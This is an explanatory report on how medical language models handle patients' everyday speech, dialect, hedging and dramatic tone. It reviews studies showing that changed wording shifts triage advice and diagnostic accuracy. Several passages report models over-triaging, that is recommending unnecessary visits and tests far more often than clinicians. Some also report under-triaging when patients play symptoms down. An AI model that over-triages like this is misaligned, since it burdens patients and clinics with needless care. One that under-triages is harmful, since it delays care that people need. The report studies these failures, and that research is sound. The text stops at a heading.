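# When medical language models misread patients' everyday speech and dialect: errors, safety consequences and remedies

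## How patients' words reach a medical language model, and what can go wrong

A medical language model is a language model used for health tasks, such as advising patients, sorting messages by urgency or drafting clinical notes. It is a neural network that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict the next word from the words before it. This training also enables it to summarise, translate and answer questions. Products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on language models.

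Patients usually describe their symptoms in the words they grew up with rather than in medical terms. They also spell by ear, switch languages mid-sentence, and understate or exaggerate symptoms. But developers have mostly tested medical models on text written by clinicians and examiners. This mismatch is a safety problem because a model that misunderstands a complaint may also miss an emergency.

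Linguists distinguish several things that people call informal language. A dialect is a variety of a language that a region or community shares, with its own regular grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. Vernacular is a community's everyday speech, as opposed to its formal or written standard. Register is the style that suits a situation, so a nurse may write "dyspnoea" in a chart but text a friend that she can't catch her breath. Code-mixing is the use of words or phrases from two or more languages in one message or conversation. Romanized text is a language normally written in another script, such as Hindi, typed in Roman letters, usually without fixed spelling. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a code-mixed, romanized WhatsApp message to an Indian maternal health service, "Baby ko goindice, Hogya", meaning that the baby has jaundice.

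### Three routes into the model

Patients' words reach a model most directly when they type a complaint into a chatbot and it answers them. In KFF's US poll, *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), 32% of adults said they had done this in the past year, most of them for quick advice. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT a health question. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) finds that some Americans use chatbots to diagnose themselves, where a misread symptom could do a lot of harm.

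Patients also write to their clinics through secure websites called portals. There, a model may draft the clinician's reply or perform triage, which means deciding how urgently a person needs care, and where. Under-triage means treating a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means treating it as more urgent. Over-triage wastes appointments and frightens people, but Abinitha Gourabathina, who led a study of altered patient messages at MIT, argues in MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* that failing to recommend a needed visit is much more harmful than recommending a needless one.

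Patients' spoken words can also reach a model through an AI scribe, which is software that records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note for the clinician to review and approve. Estimates of how many doctors use one vary widely. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% of the 598 British general practitioners surveyed were using one, while *Ambient AI in primary care*, which surveyed 1,003 in August 2025, put the figure at 14%.

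Finally, software can search existing notes, for instance to extract facts from thousands of old records for research. The clinicians who wrote those notes may have left out the patients' own words. Nations, Camino and Walker (1985), in *"Hidden" popular illnesses in primary care*, studied 73 patients from rural Appalachia at a university clinic. Thirty-three of them presented a total of 54 complaints in folk terms, including "high blood", "nerves", "sugar" and "fallin' out". The physicians recorded 92 of the 130 complaints that fitted biomedical categories, but formally recorded none of the 54 folk complaints. A program searching those charts would have missed the folk complaints even if it understood the terms.

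### Four kinds of failure

Suppose a patient says, "I've got sugar, and I nearly fell out at church this morning." No study tested this sentence, but its vocabulary is real. TNGenWeb's *Folk Medicine Lexicon*, a word list from south central Appalachia, defines "sugar" as a diabetic condition. The *Glossary of Culture-Bound Syndromes* describes "falling out" as episodes of sudden collapse in the Southern US and the Caribbean. The patient means that they have diabetes and almost fainted this morning. If they take insulin, that could mean dangerously low blood sugar.

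In a capture error, the patient's words are recorded wrongly before any interpretation begins. Speech recognition might turn "nearly fell out" (almost fainted) into "never fell out", for example, and no later step can recover the original meaning unless somebody who heard the patient notices the mistake. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies, warns that low average error rates can conceal clinically significant mistakes over negation. It also reports that systems often garbled or dropped sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which can be a patient's whole answer to a yes-or-no question. Autocorrect can cause capture errors in typed messages too, by changing a word before the patient presses send.

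In a reading error, the model receives the patient's words correctly but misunderstands them. It might take "sugar" to mean sweets and "fell out" to mean quarrelled with another churchgoer. "Fell out" has other senses too. In *From a post to Facebook*, on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Gray (2012) remembered an older generation using it to mean burst into laughter.

A decision error occurs when a model interprets a message correctly but still makes the wrong decision. For example, it might summarize a message as "patient with diabetes, near-faint today" and label it "non-urgent". Khullar and colleagues found that, with romanized messages, models often inferred the sender's meaning correctly and then assigned the wrong label.

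Speaker bias means that the model changes its answer because of who the speaker seems to be, although the clinical facts are the same. "Sugar" (diabetes) and "fell out" (fainted) hint at the speaker's region or age, and perhaps their schooling or race. Suppose the model correctly summarises complaints from two patients. It sends the one who writes "I have diabetes and almost fainted" to a doctor the same day, but tells the one who writes "I have sugar and almost fell out" to rest at home. The model may have given different advice because of what the wording hinted about each speaker.

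Researchers look for such differences with a paired test, which gives a model the same clinical facts in two wordings and compares the answers. If the answers differ, the wording mattered, but the cause could be a misread word, an unstable label or a prejudice about the speaker. Having the model restate the complaint in plain terms exposes many misreadings, although a correct restatement does not guarantee that the model used it in reaching its answer. Researchers can also keep the wording constant and change only what the message reveals about the speaker. Identifying the cause matters because a glossary of dialect words might correct a misreading but would not help a model that already had the meaning right.

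### Why everyday speech is harder for a model

Language models cope with lay language far better than earlier software did. In an example from *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025), ChatGPT translates "pins and needles in my arms" into the medical term paraesthesia before suggesting causes. This ability comes from training text that includes forums, question-and-answer sites and popular health articles, where people use lay and medical words side by side. Unusual slang and rare dialect phrases still cause misunderstandings, according to the same paper. There are at least four likely reasons for this.

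One problem is that a model learns little about expressions that are rare in its training text, and some communities' speech is scarce there. The best-documented case is African American English, a rule-governed variety that many, but not all, Black Americans and some other people use. *Data Caricatures* (2025), which calls it African American Language, found that open collections of training text often underrepresent and misrepresent it. The automated filters developers use to remove toxic or low-quality writing may be partly responsible. The paper cites earlier evidence that the block list for C4, a large collection of web text, removes this variety disproportionately.

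Some words have both an everyday and a medical meaning, or several medical meanings. In the Appalachian list from TNGenWeb, "high blood" can mean high blood pressure, too much blood in the body, high blood sugar or a high blood count. "Side pleurisy" can mean an inflamed lining of the lungs or appendicitis. A clinician who knows the phrase would ask which meaning the patient intends. A model that answers without asking has to pick one, and the most common meaning in its training text may not be the most common in east Tennessee.

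Unfamiliar spellings cause trouble even before a model processes a message, when a component called a tokenizer cuts the text into pieces, or tokens, from a fixed stock. Common words usually have their own token, while unfamiliar spellings are usually split into several. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (2025) gives the example of "doing", which might be a single token, while "doin" splits into "do" and "in", two words that together don't mean "doing". Models can often use context to work out the meaning, but a message with many such spellings gives them less context to use. Messages in romanized Hindi are full of these spellings, as one word may be spelled many ways.

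The last reason is that testing can leave the other problems unnoticed. Gourabathina told MIT News that developers often train and test models on medical exam questions, and clinics then use them for tasks that are pretty far from that. A model could misread "sugar" every time and still do well on an exam that always calls the condition "type 2 diabetes mellitus". Tests that vary how patients speak can reveal such errors. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) ran multi-turn consultations with patient personas of differing education, fluency, occupation and mood while keeping the clinical content fixed. All the models diagnosed markedly better when the histories were more organized and medically precise. Accuracy rose almost step by step from the lowest education level to the highest, and fell substantially when the patient's language was broken. Because the patients were simulated, the size of the effect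 in a real clinic is uncertain.

### The earlier remedy: word lists

Patients and health professionals don't always know each other's words, a problem that is older than language models. Patrick, Monga and colleagues (2001) called it the consumer vocabulary problem in *Evaluation of Controlled Vocabulary Resources for Development of a Consumer Entry Vocabulary*. The standard remedy was a consumer health vocabulary, a list that links lay terms to medical concepts so that a search for "heart attack" also finds material on myocardial infarction.

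Patrick's team tried to build one for diabetes. They started with existing medical term banks, chiefly the Metathesaurus, a US database that links terms from more than 50 health vocabularies, and added folk terms from a long-running survey of American regional speech. In the survey's *Health and Disease* questions, from the Dictionary of American Regional English, people completed sentences such as "Just as she came to the door, she ____", for someone who suddenly loses consciousness. The team then paired terms from texts by patients with related terms from texts by physicians, and counted how many pairs the enlarged resources could connect. The Metathesaurus connected about 23% of the pairs, and a European term bank connected 16%. Web searches did improve when the physician's term replaced the patient's, with more professional, academic and government sites in the first 20 results.

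Later lists were much larger. The open-access Consumer Health Vocabulary reached 152,338 terms by the count in *Ranking Medical Terms to Support Expansion of Lay Language Resources*. Size did not solve the problem, partly because the lists took so much labour to build. *Development of a Consumer Health Vocabulary by Mining Health Forum Texts* describes building them by hand as inefficient and unscalable, and although later teams had algorithms propose terms, people still reviewed them. Slang keeps changing in the meantime, and the open-access list was last updated in 2011, according to *An automated method to enrich consumer health vocabularies using GloVe word embeddings*. Patrick and colleagues had assumed from the outset that some current vocabulary would always be missing from any list, however much anyone spent on it.

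A fixed list also has no good way to choose among the four meanings of "high blood", and even a correct match can lose information. Patrick and colleagues cite a study in which people who said they had "sugar" were more likely than those who said "diabetes" to think their condition was curable and not serious. A doctor would want to know that, but the clue is lost if a program replaces "sugar" with "diabetes" without showing the change. Gaps are easier to spot in a list than in a language model, however. The lookup returns nothing when a term is missing, whereas a model that has never properly learned a phrase will usually produce a fluent answer anyway.

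### From a wrong answer to a harmed patient

A wrong output harms a patient only when someone acts on it or fails to act because of it. The most common worry is delay, where the churchgoer stays at home or the message sits at the bottom of the clinic's queue while the blood sugar keeps falling. A patient may also get the wrong drug or dose if a model mistakes one substance for another or a transcript garbles an instruction. O'Kane and colleagues describe a speech system that changed an orthodontist's instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. A third risk is a false record, since the next doctor, or any software that later searches the chart, may rely on a note that wrongly reads "no fainting".

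How likely a clinician is to catch the mistake depends on how the patient's words reach the model. With a chatbot there is no clinician, so only the patient can catch it. The patient can correct an obvious misreading, such as advice about cutting down on sweets, but can hardly spot a wrong triage decision, and cannot detect speaker bias without knowing what the model would have told somebody else. In a portal, the clinician reads the message before replying, and *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that AI-drafted replies almost always needed edits before being sent. The clinician's check protects against a bad draft, but less against a bad triage label, which has already delayed the message by the time the clinician opens it.

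A doctor who uses a scribe is better placed to catch errors, having heard the patient speak. In one study that O'Kane and colleagues cite, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions are harder to catch than wrong words because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. A doctor who didn't understand "fell out" when the patient said it won't notice if the note leaves it out.

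Staff may also not review every output closely. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used AI for documentation at least weekly. Those users said they checked, on average, about 70% of outputs line by line, and those who trusted the tools more tended to check less. The sample is small and the figures are self-reported, so the true rate could well be lower.

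Of these users, 64% had encountered at least one clinically relevant error, which the questionnaire defined as one that could have affected a patient had it gone into the record uncorrected. Most of the research likewise measures potential harm. O´Kane and colleagues report that 44% of the invented sentences in AI-written notes counted as major harm, meaning that they could change a diagnosis or treatment if nobody fixed them. To count actual injuries, researchers would have to find out whether a clinician corrected the model's answer, whether the patient took the advice, and what happened to the patient's health. Most studies of everyday speech and dialect examine only the model's answer, so the number of people hurt is unknown. Injuries may be far less common than errors because people catch mistakes, but there may also be injuries that nobody ever traced back to a model.

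## Hedged, emphatic and informal patient messages: the MIT experiments

Abinitha Gourabathina's group at MIT has run three paired tests of whether a patient's tone changes a model's advice. The first, *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025), rewrote patients' messages to sound more anxious, more dramatic or more carelessly typed. Models often changed their advice, and sometimes told people who needed care to manage at home. The group's later studies also found that tone affects advice, but the models recommended too much care overall, which makes it harder to conclude that models deny care to people who write informally.

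### How the team altered the messages

The messages came from two collections. OncQA contains simulated questions from cancer patients, each with a short fictional medical summary generated by GPT-4. The other collection contains real posts from r/AskaDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask doctors health questions. After removing cases in which gender matters medically, such as ovarian cancer, the team had 61 OncQA cases and 147 Reddit posts.

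The MIT researchers altered each message in nine ways. They used Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta, to swap the patient's gender, remove it, add hedges ("uncertain"), or add exclamations and intensifiers ("colorful"). They used simple code to turn full stops into exclamation marks, put everything in capitals, put everything in lower case, insert typos at 3% of characters, or scatter extra spaces. Hedging represented patients with health anxiety, and colorful language represented patients with a dramatic disposition. Typos and extra spaces represented people with limited English or little skill with computers.

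In one OncQA case, a 51-year-old woman on immunotherapy for melanoma asks about a rash. Her medical summary stays the same in these three versions, and only her message changes:

| Version | How she reports the rash | How she asks about it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "I've developed a rash on my arms and legs" | "Is this a side effect of my treatment" |
| Colorful | "Oh god, I've developed a rash" | "Is this really a side effect" |
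| Uncertain | "I think I've developed a rash" | "Is this perhaps a side effect", ending with "I'm not sure" |

GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and Palmyra-Med, a model specialised for medicine, replied to each version as if they were the patient's doctor. Llama-3-8B then extracted yes-or-no answers to three questions from the free-text replies: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should come in for a visit, and whether they need a further resource, such as a lab test, scan or referral.

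### Shifted, reduced and wrongly reduced care

Gourabathina and colleagues counted changed answers in three ways, because a changed answer isn't necessarily worse. Suppose a rewrite changes a model's self-management advice for 12 patients out of 100. The model starts telling seven of them to manage at home and stops telling the other five to. According to clinicians, four of the seven needed more care than that. The rate of shifted care is then 12%, the rate of reduced care 7%, and the rate of wrongly reduced care 4%.

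Models also change their answers when nothing in the message has changed, because at the settings the team chose they pick their words partly at random. The team therefore put each original message to the models several times and subtracted this background rate. A figure of 12.93 below means that the rewrite produced 12.93 percentage points more changes than simply asking again. These are the results for self-management, averaged over the four models and both collections:

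| Alteration | Shifted care | Reduced care | Wrongly reduced care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorful | 12.93 | 6.52 | 5.90 |
| Uncertain | 9.78 | 3.01 | 2.27 |
| Gender swapped | 7.82 | 5.15 | 5.07 |
| Gender removed | 7.38 | 3.07 | 3.28 |
| Typos | 7.01 | 0.96 | 1.79 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.77 | 3.54 | 3.05 |
| Extra spaces | 6.40 | 3.55 | 3.09 |
| Lower case | 5.97 | 5.16 | 4.57 |
| Capitals | 5.43 | 3.57 | 2.94 |
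| Average, as published | 7.31 | 4.55 | 4.12 |

The colorful rewrite had the largest effect in all three columns. About half of its 12.93 points were moves towards self-management, and the rest were moves away from it. Typos changed a fair amount of advice, but their effect on reduced care was too small to distinguish from chance.

Unlike in the worked example, the last column sometimes exceeds the one before it, probably because the team could judge a reduction wrong only where it had a clinician's answer. It had one for 80% of OncQA and 60% of the Reddit posts. The published averages differ slightly from the plain means of the nine rows, which are 7.7, 3.8 and 3.6.

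A patient can treat a problem at home and still see a doctor, so the question about visits measures lost care more directly than the question about home treatment. The effects on visit advice were smaller. The colorful rewrite shifted this advice by 5.42 points, and its figure for wrongly removed visits was 3.64, compared with an average of 2.73 across all the alterations. No patient received any of this advice, so these figures measure model error rather than harm.

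### What the "7 to 9 percent" refers to

MIT News reported a 7 to 9 percent increase in self-management suggestions for all nine alterations. In the paper, that range covers shifts both towards and away from self-management advice. The paper's figure for shifts towards self-management is about 5%, and about 4% for patients who should have had more care. Not every alteration falls within the 7 to 9 percent range, as the table shows.

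The changes went in both directions, so the models' overall accuracy on these messages stayed the same. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have overlooked the problem, because a needless appointment and a missed one lower the score equally.

The ranking of the alterations is less certain than it appears. When the team reran the test with the randomness turned off, swapping the patient's gender changed 32.5% of self-management answers, while the colorful rewrite changed only 25.5%. These results are hard to interpret because the table lists a rate of 24% for the unaltered messages, but the text gives it as zero.

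A separate experiment used 1,333 written cases from medical exams and dermatology collections, which GPT-4 also turned into conversations by playing both patient and doctor. Diagnostic accuracy fell by about 7 points on average under the seven alterations tested. Gourabathina and colleagues say the problem is amplified in conversation, but the average drop was almost identical for the original written case (7.5 points) and the multi-turn conversation (7.6). The team left out the uncertain and colorful rewrites because clinicians, not patients, had written the cases, so the conversations provide no evidence about tone.

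Under most alterations, the models changed their visit advice more for women than for men, and more often wrongly told women not to come in. When the text contained stray spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women.

Similar gaps appeared after the team removed all gender markers and had each model guess the writer's gender, although no model guessed correctly more than 60% of the time. The gaps could reflect speaker bias, but the guesses may also have depended on how ill the patients were, since GPT-4 recommended urgent action for none of the OncQA patients it guessed were women.

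### MedPerturb: the same messages in front of human readers

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compares models with human readers to test whether people react to tone in the same way. MedPerturb contains 800 texts built from 200 cases. Half the cases come from OncQA and Reddit, and each appears in its original form and in versions with the patient's gender swapped, the gender removed, or the tone made uncertain or colorful. The other half are exam-style cases, which the team also turned into conversations and summaries. The set of models was nearly the same as before, but this time they answered the three questions directly with yes or no.

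The human readers were 36 US medical students. Three of them read each text, and they often disagreed. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was between 0.2 and 0.4, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their answers are a weak standard for correct triage, and the team did not use them to grade the models.

On the OncQA and Reddit messages, the students recommended self-management about 37% more often than the models did. Most of the models almost never recommended it for the cancer patients and recommended a test or referral nearly every time. If a clinic used these models for triage, the more obvious problem would be too many appointments and tests.

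This doesn't contradict the first study, which counted changes from each model's own earlier answer. A model might send 95 of 100 patients to the clinic, but only 91 after somebody rewrites their messages in a more dramatic tone. It still sends in more people than most doctors would, so "models deny care" describes its overall behaviour poorly. But four patients have lost a visit because of the new wording, and some of them may have needed it.

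Part of the 37% gap may also come from differences in the instructions given to the students and the models. The students' instructions explained that a patient can both manage at home and book a visit, and included a worked example with "yes" to both. The models' prompt lacked that explanation. A model that interpreted "self-manage at home" as "instead of seeing a doctor" would answer "no" far more often than a student who assessed the patient the same way.

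### Were the models really more sensitive than the students?

Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that tone and gender influenced the models more than the students. Their measure is mutual information, which captures how well a group's answers to the original messages predict its answers to the rewrites:

$$\mathrm{MI} = \sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here *a* and *b* are the yes-or-no answers to the original and the rewrite. No student read two versions of the same case, so the students' scores come from comparing different people's answers. A higher score is supposed to mean steadier judgment, and the students scored higher on nearly every comparison.

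This measure gives low scores to any respondent who almost always gives the same answer. If a model answers "no" to self-management for every message in both versions, its answers are perfectly consistent, but every probability in the formula is 1, the logarithm of 1 is 0, and the model scores zero, as if it had answered at random. A model that answers "yes" to half the originals and to the same half of the rewrites gets the maximum score. Most of the models gave nearly the same answer every time on self-management and tests, at least for OncQA, so their low scores on those questions are weak evidence of instability.

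The students' answers also seem to have changed more than the conclusion suggests. The majority answers of students and models about self-management matched in 38% of cases for the original OncQA messages and 94% for the colorful versions. The team attributes this mainly to fewer self-management suggestions. But the models had hardly ever suggested self-management for the original messages, so most of the change must have been in the students' answers.

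The students may have had good reason to answer differently. In one OncQA case, a woman on chemotherapy writes that she feels lightheaded and almost passed out getting out of bed. In the colorful version, she is "totally freaked out" and asks whether she should be "heading to the emergency room, pronto". In the uncertain version, she suggests low blood pressure as a cause and asks whether a drink of water might help. A doctor could reasonably treat those as three different messages. The rewritten OncQA texts were also longer, averaging 159 words in the colorful version and 168 in the uncertain one, compared with 108 in the original. In the first study, the same small model added only about 17 words to the average OncQA text in the colorful version and 7 in the uncertain one.

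### Expressive tone is not dialect

None of these rewrites uses dialect. MIT News described colorful language as "slang or dramatic expressions", but Llama-3-8B's instructions were to add exclamations such as "good heavens" and "woah" and adverbs such as "really" and "very", which any model can interpret. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a model would understand a dialect phrase such as "I nearly fell out". The changed answers are more likely to be decision errors or speaker bias than reading errors.

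The typos are not much like real ones either. The altered rash message contains "feWw days" and "somekthing", because the code inserted letters at random. People with limited English tend to make patterned mistakes with tense, articles or word choice, and people who spell by ear misspell words in ways that sound right. A model could handle random letters better or worse than it handles those patterns.

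It is also unclear how well the first study's yes-or-no labels captured free-text advice. Doctors and chatbots often give conditional advice, such as to stay at home unless a fever develops. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), 60% of 720 free-text triage answers from six frontier models made urgent care depend on something the model hadn't been told. This was equally common whether or not the researchers had rewritten the case in a patient's style. When Llama-3-8B had to turn such a reply into a single label, a small change in phrasing could have flipped the label while the advice stayed much the same. The MIT team checked the labels by hand, which should have caught plain mistakes, but conditional answers still would not have fit a yes-or-no label.

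### A stricter repeat, and the models of 2026

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the group's latest study, reduces some of these weaknesses. It replaced the students with ten practising physicians, who averaged 12 years of experience and agreed with one another far more (kappa of 0.80 to 0.87). GPT-4o wrote milder versions of the messages, with at most one or two intensifiers or hedges in a sentence. The physicians' majority vote on each original message served as the answer key. The study tested five models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1-32B, MedGemma-27B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B.

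Most of the models again recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewrites often made this worse. Changing the tone also lowered accuracy. The colorful rewrite reduced GPT-4o's accuracy by about 10 points on both the Reddit posts and OncQA.

The physicians' accuracy also fell by about 5 points, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell by about as much. This suggests that such changes do affect human clinicians' accuracy somewhat, although MIT News reported in 2025, citing follow-up work by the team, that they don't. Part of the physicians' drop is artificial, because their own votes on the originals set the answer key.

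The team then discarded every case in which the physicians' majority answer differed between the two versions, in case the rewrite had changed the medical meaning. This removed between 9% and 27% of the tone comparisons, depending on the question. The physicians' majority answers to the remaining cases were therefore the same by design, but the models still changed their answers. GPT-4o's accuracy on the visit question fell from 96.0% to 86.6% when the patient hedged. Averaged over the gender and tone rewrites, Qwen and DeepSeek lost 13 to 14 points, GPT-4o and Llama about 3.5, and MedGemma 1.3. This is the group's best evidence that models react to wording when doctors don't, although Gourabathina and colleagues point out that two messages can get the same yes-or-no answer from physicians without being medically equivalent.

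The direction of the error varied from case to case. One patient had stomach pain after a spicy lunch, and none of the five models recommended a test. When a few hedges were added, all five did, though the physicians thought no test was needed in either version. Another patient, with cancer, had found swallowing difficult and painful for a week. The hedged version added just two words, changing "difficulty" to "some difficulty" and asking whether this was "likely" a side effect. Four of the five models then made the dangerous error of dropping both the visit and the tests, which the physicians wanted in both versions.

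Most differences in accuracy between male and female patients were too small to distinguish from chance. The main exception was MedGemma, which was consistently less accurate for women on the visit question.

All five models were already old when the study appeared, and nobody seems to have repeated the nine alterations on the strongest models of 2026. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) is only a partial substitute. It found that changing the model that wrote the patients' messages from Claude Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.4 changed average accuracy by only 0.8 points. This is weak evidence that small differences in wording matter little, but the messages were not written to sound anxious or dramatic. When the chatbots gave a one-sentence recommendation, they over-triaged 39.6% of cases and under-triaged 1.4%, erring towards caution as the models in MedPerturb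 did.

*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health, a recent consumer product, erred in both directions, under-triaging 51.6% of clear emergencies and over-triaging 64.8% of cases that needed only home care.

*SIM-UT* (2026) comes closest to testing hedging on recent systems. It ran more than 5,000 conversation turns between simulated patients and triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma. The chatbots correctly identified emergencies at first, including vaginal bleeding in pregnancy and suspected meningitis in a child. When the simulated patient then played the symptoms down, they lowered the urgency and closed the conversation without further action. According to *SIM-UT*, the patients had added no clinical information. That seems right for "literally just a tiny amount", which mostly restates the symptom in a calmer tone. It is more doubtful for "it's basically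 stopped" or "I'm not in any pain", which a doctor would want to ask about before deciding whether they changed anything.

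## The same medical cases retold in patients' own voices

The MIT rewrites changed the tone of a patient's message but kept most of its content. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a model retell whole exam cases as patients might tell them, then gave the retellings to 12 other language models. All 12 got more answers wrong than on the original cases. Because exam questions have an answer key, the team could see whether a changed answer was also a worse one. It is less clear why accuracy fell, and a later study of much stronger models found almost no effect.

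### Three versions of each case

The cases come from MedQA, a public collection of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each describes a patient in a paragraph and offers four options for, say, the most likely diagnosis or the best treatment. Singh and colleagues drew 1,000 questions that included some history the patient had reported.

A small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, retold each case in three voices. The clinical voice is the third-person prose of a medical chart. In the socioeconomic voice, the patient describes the illness along with worries about money and work. In the cultural voice, the patient talks about family, tradition and duty, and describes the body in metaphors. The instructions prohibited demographic labels and stock phrases such as "my family insisted".

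An automated auditor then listed the facts in the original case and checked that each one appeared in the retelling in some form. The team regenerated any retelling that was missing a fact. Three physicians also rated 300 of the 3,000 retellings and found no fact missing or altered.

The auditor checked for lost facts but not for new ones, and the generator added plenty:

| | Clinical | Socioeconomic | Cultural |
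|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words (original: 137) | 117 | 261 | 301 |
| Gives the age in figures | 99.9% | 50.7% | 52.1% |
| Adds a clinically relevant detail | 22.6% | 85.9% | 79.3% |
| Physicians' realism score, from 1 to 5 | 4.89 | 4.64 | 4.19 |

A relevant detail is one that could change the diagnosis or treatment, such as a home remedy or an exposure. The percentages come from one judge model. Two other judge models gave different percentages, but in both sets of results the patient voices added far more than the clinical voice.

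The team tested 12 open models, which anyone can download, with 3 billion to 24 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Hospitals can run models of this size on their own computers. Ten were general models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and Phi families, and two had extra medical training. Each model received one retelling at a time with the four answer options and had to reply with a single letter. The team turned off the random variation in word choice that had complicated the MIT results.

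### More errors in every model

The models' average accuracy was 0.635 in the clinical voice, 0.546 in the socioeconomic voice and 0.531 in the cultural voice. The error rates are therefore 0.365, 0.454 and 0.469. The two patient voices average 0.4615, and dividing this by the clinical error rate gives the rise in errors:

$$\frac{0.4615}{0.365} \approx 1.26$$

Out of 1,000 cases, the average model got about 365 wrong when they were written in a clinical voice and about 462 wrong when they were written in a patient's voice, an increase of 26%.

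The cultural voice was the harder of the two patient voices for 10 of the 12 models. To see how large a gap could arise by chance, the team shuffled the voice labels at random. With shuffled labels, the gap between the clinical voice and the lower-scoring patient voice exceeded 2.7 points only 5% of the time. The smallest real gap was 6.9 points.

Larger models were more accurate overall, but their accuracy didn't fall any less when the cases were retold in patients' voices. The largest, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, dropped from 75.2% in the clinical voice to 61.8% in the cultural one. With only 12 models in a fairly narrow range of sizes, the team could have missed a modest benefit from scale. Medical training didn't obviously help either, since MedGemma 4B had the second-largest gap.

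### The shopkeeper with dementia

One of the cases concerns a 53-year-old shopkeeper who, over eight months, has become irritable and rude to customers. He mismanages his money, struggles to find words, and has accused a customer of using black magic on his shop. The correct answer is Pick's disease, a form of frontotemporal dementia, which often starts with changes in behaviour and language. One of the wrong options is Lewy body dementia, which is known for visual hallucinations. The shopkeeper has none, and all three versions include that fact. These are the answers of the 11 models that could also complete the team's later tests:

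| Voice | How the text rules out hallucinations | Pick's disease | Lewy body dementia | Huntington's disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | He "denies" them | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Socioeconomic | "I ain't seeing things" | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Cultural | "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there" | 2 | 8 | 1 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the models mistook the phantoms in the cultural version for a symptom. That would be what this report calls a reading error, and a dangerous one, because it turns a denial into a complaint. But the models chose Lewy body dementia just as often in the socioeconomic version, which doesn't mention phantoms. That version plainly denies hallucinations and, because of a quirk in the generator, ends with the entire original exam question, which also rules them out. The metaphor may have contributed to the errors in the cultural version, but it can't be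 the general explanation.

The clinical version may have made the question easier, because its wording already contains part of the diagnosis. The original question describes a man who "sometimes behaves very rudely to the customers" and has problems managing his finances. The clinical retelling calls this "social disinhibition" and "executive dysfunction", textbook terms for frontotemporal dementia that appear in neither the original question nor the patient versions.

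If this happened in many cases, some of the 26% arose because the clinical wording helped the models, not because the patient's wording hurt them. The main results can't show whether it did, because they compare the patient voices with the clinical retelling and not with the original exam question. A patient who says "I've been acting real nasty" would be at a disadvantage either way, but if the clinical wording helped, the remedy would have more to do with supplying medical terms than with helping models understand slang.

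### Length, added detail and missing ages

The patient retellings were more than twice as long as the clinical ones, usually contained extra details, and were often vague about the patient's age. Any of these differences could mislead a model even without the change in voice, so the team checked each one.

The length of the retellings made almost no difference to the gap between the clinical voice and the average of the patient voices, which was 9.4 points for the shorter half and 9.8 for the longer half. Added detail didn't explain the gap either. In the 344 cases where neither patient version added more than one relevant detail, the gap was still 9.4 points, compared with 9.6 overall.

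Leaving out the patient's age widened the gap slightly, by 2.1 points for each patient retelling that lacked a numeric age. In the 299 cases where both patient versions gave one, the gap was 8.5 points. The strictest check used the 106 cases in which both patient versions stated the age and neither added more than one relevant detail. The gap in those cases was 6.5 points, about a third smaller than in the full set. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 10.5 points, so missing ages and added details could explain most of the gap or none of it.

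Memorisation could also explain the gap. A model that saw the original question in training might recognise the clinical retelling more easily because its wording is closer to the original. The gap was similar for cases from MedQA's training and test portions (9.7 and 9.0 points). But the test portion has been public since 2020, so models may have trained on it too, and only 139 of the cases came from it. The comparison therefore rules out only a large effect.

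### When the whole original case was there

The shopkeeper's case was one of 84 in which the generator appended the full original question to the socioeconomic account. Missing information therefore can't explain the models' mistakes on these cases, but they were still 6.8 points less accurate than with the clinical retelling. Singh and colleagues treat the result as suggestive because the 84 cases are not a random sample and the clinical version may again have been easier than the original.

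It does suggest that the patient's story can interfere with facts the model already has. In other research on MedQA, much shorter additions had the same effect. For *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o write non-clinical sentences using medical terms from the wrong options, then inserted the sentences into the questions. *EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) found that distractors of this kind lowered the accuracy of nine open models by 7 to 13 points.

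Hong and colleagues then selected especially misleading sentences, and the same models lost 19 to 32 points. One such sentence mentions that the patient's aunt has a parrot with "teardrop-shaped feathers". A Llama model then switched from the correct answer, smudge cells, to teardrop cells.

A single irrelevant sentence could therefore reduce a model's accuracy as much as a patient narrative did in the test by Singh and colleagues. Their retellings contain many sentences about insurance payments, worried sons and account books. Some of the lost accuracy may be due to this material rather than the way the patient speaks. In that case, digressions would cause the same problem even in flawless medical English, and a patient who described only the symptoms might avoid it despite speaking in broad dialect.

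### One generator's idea of a patient

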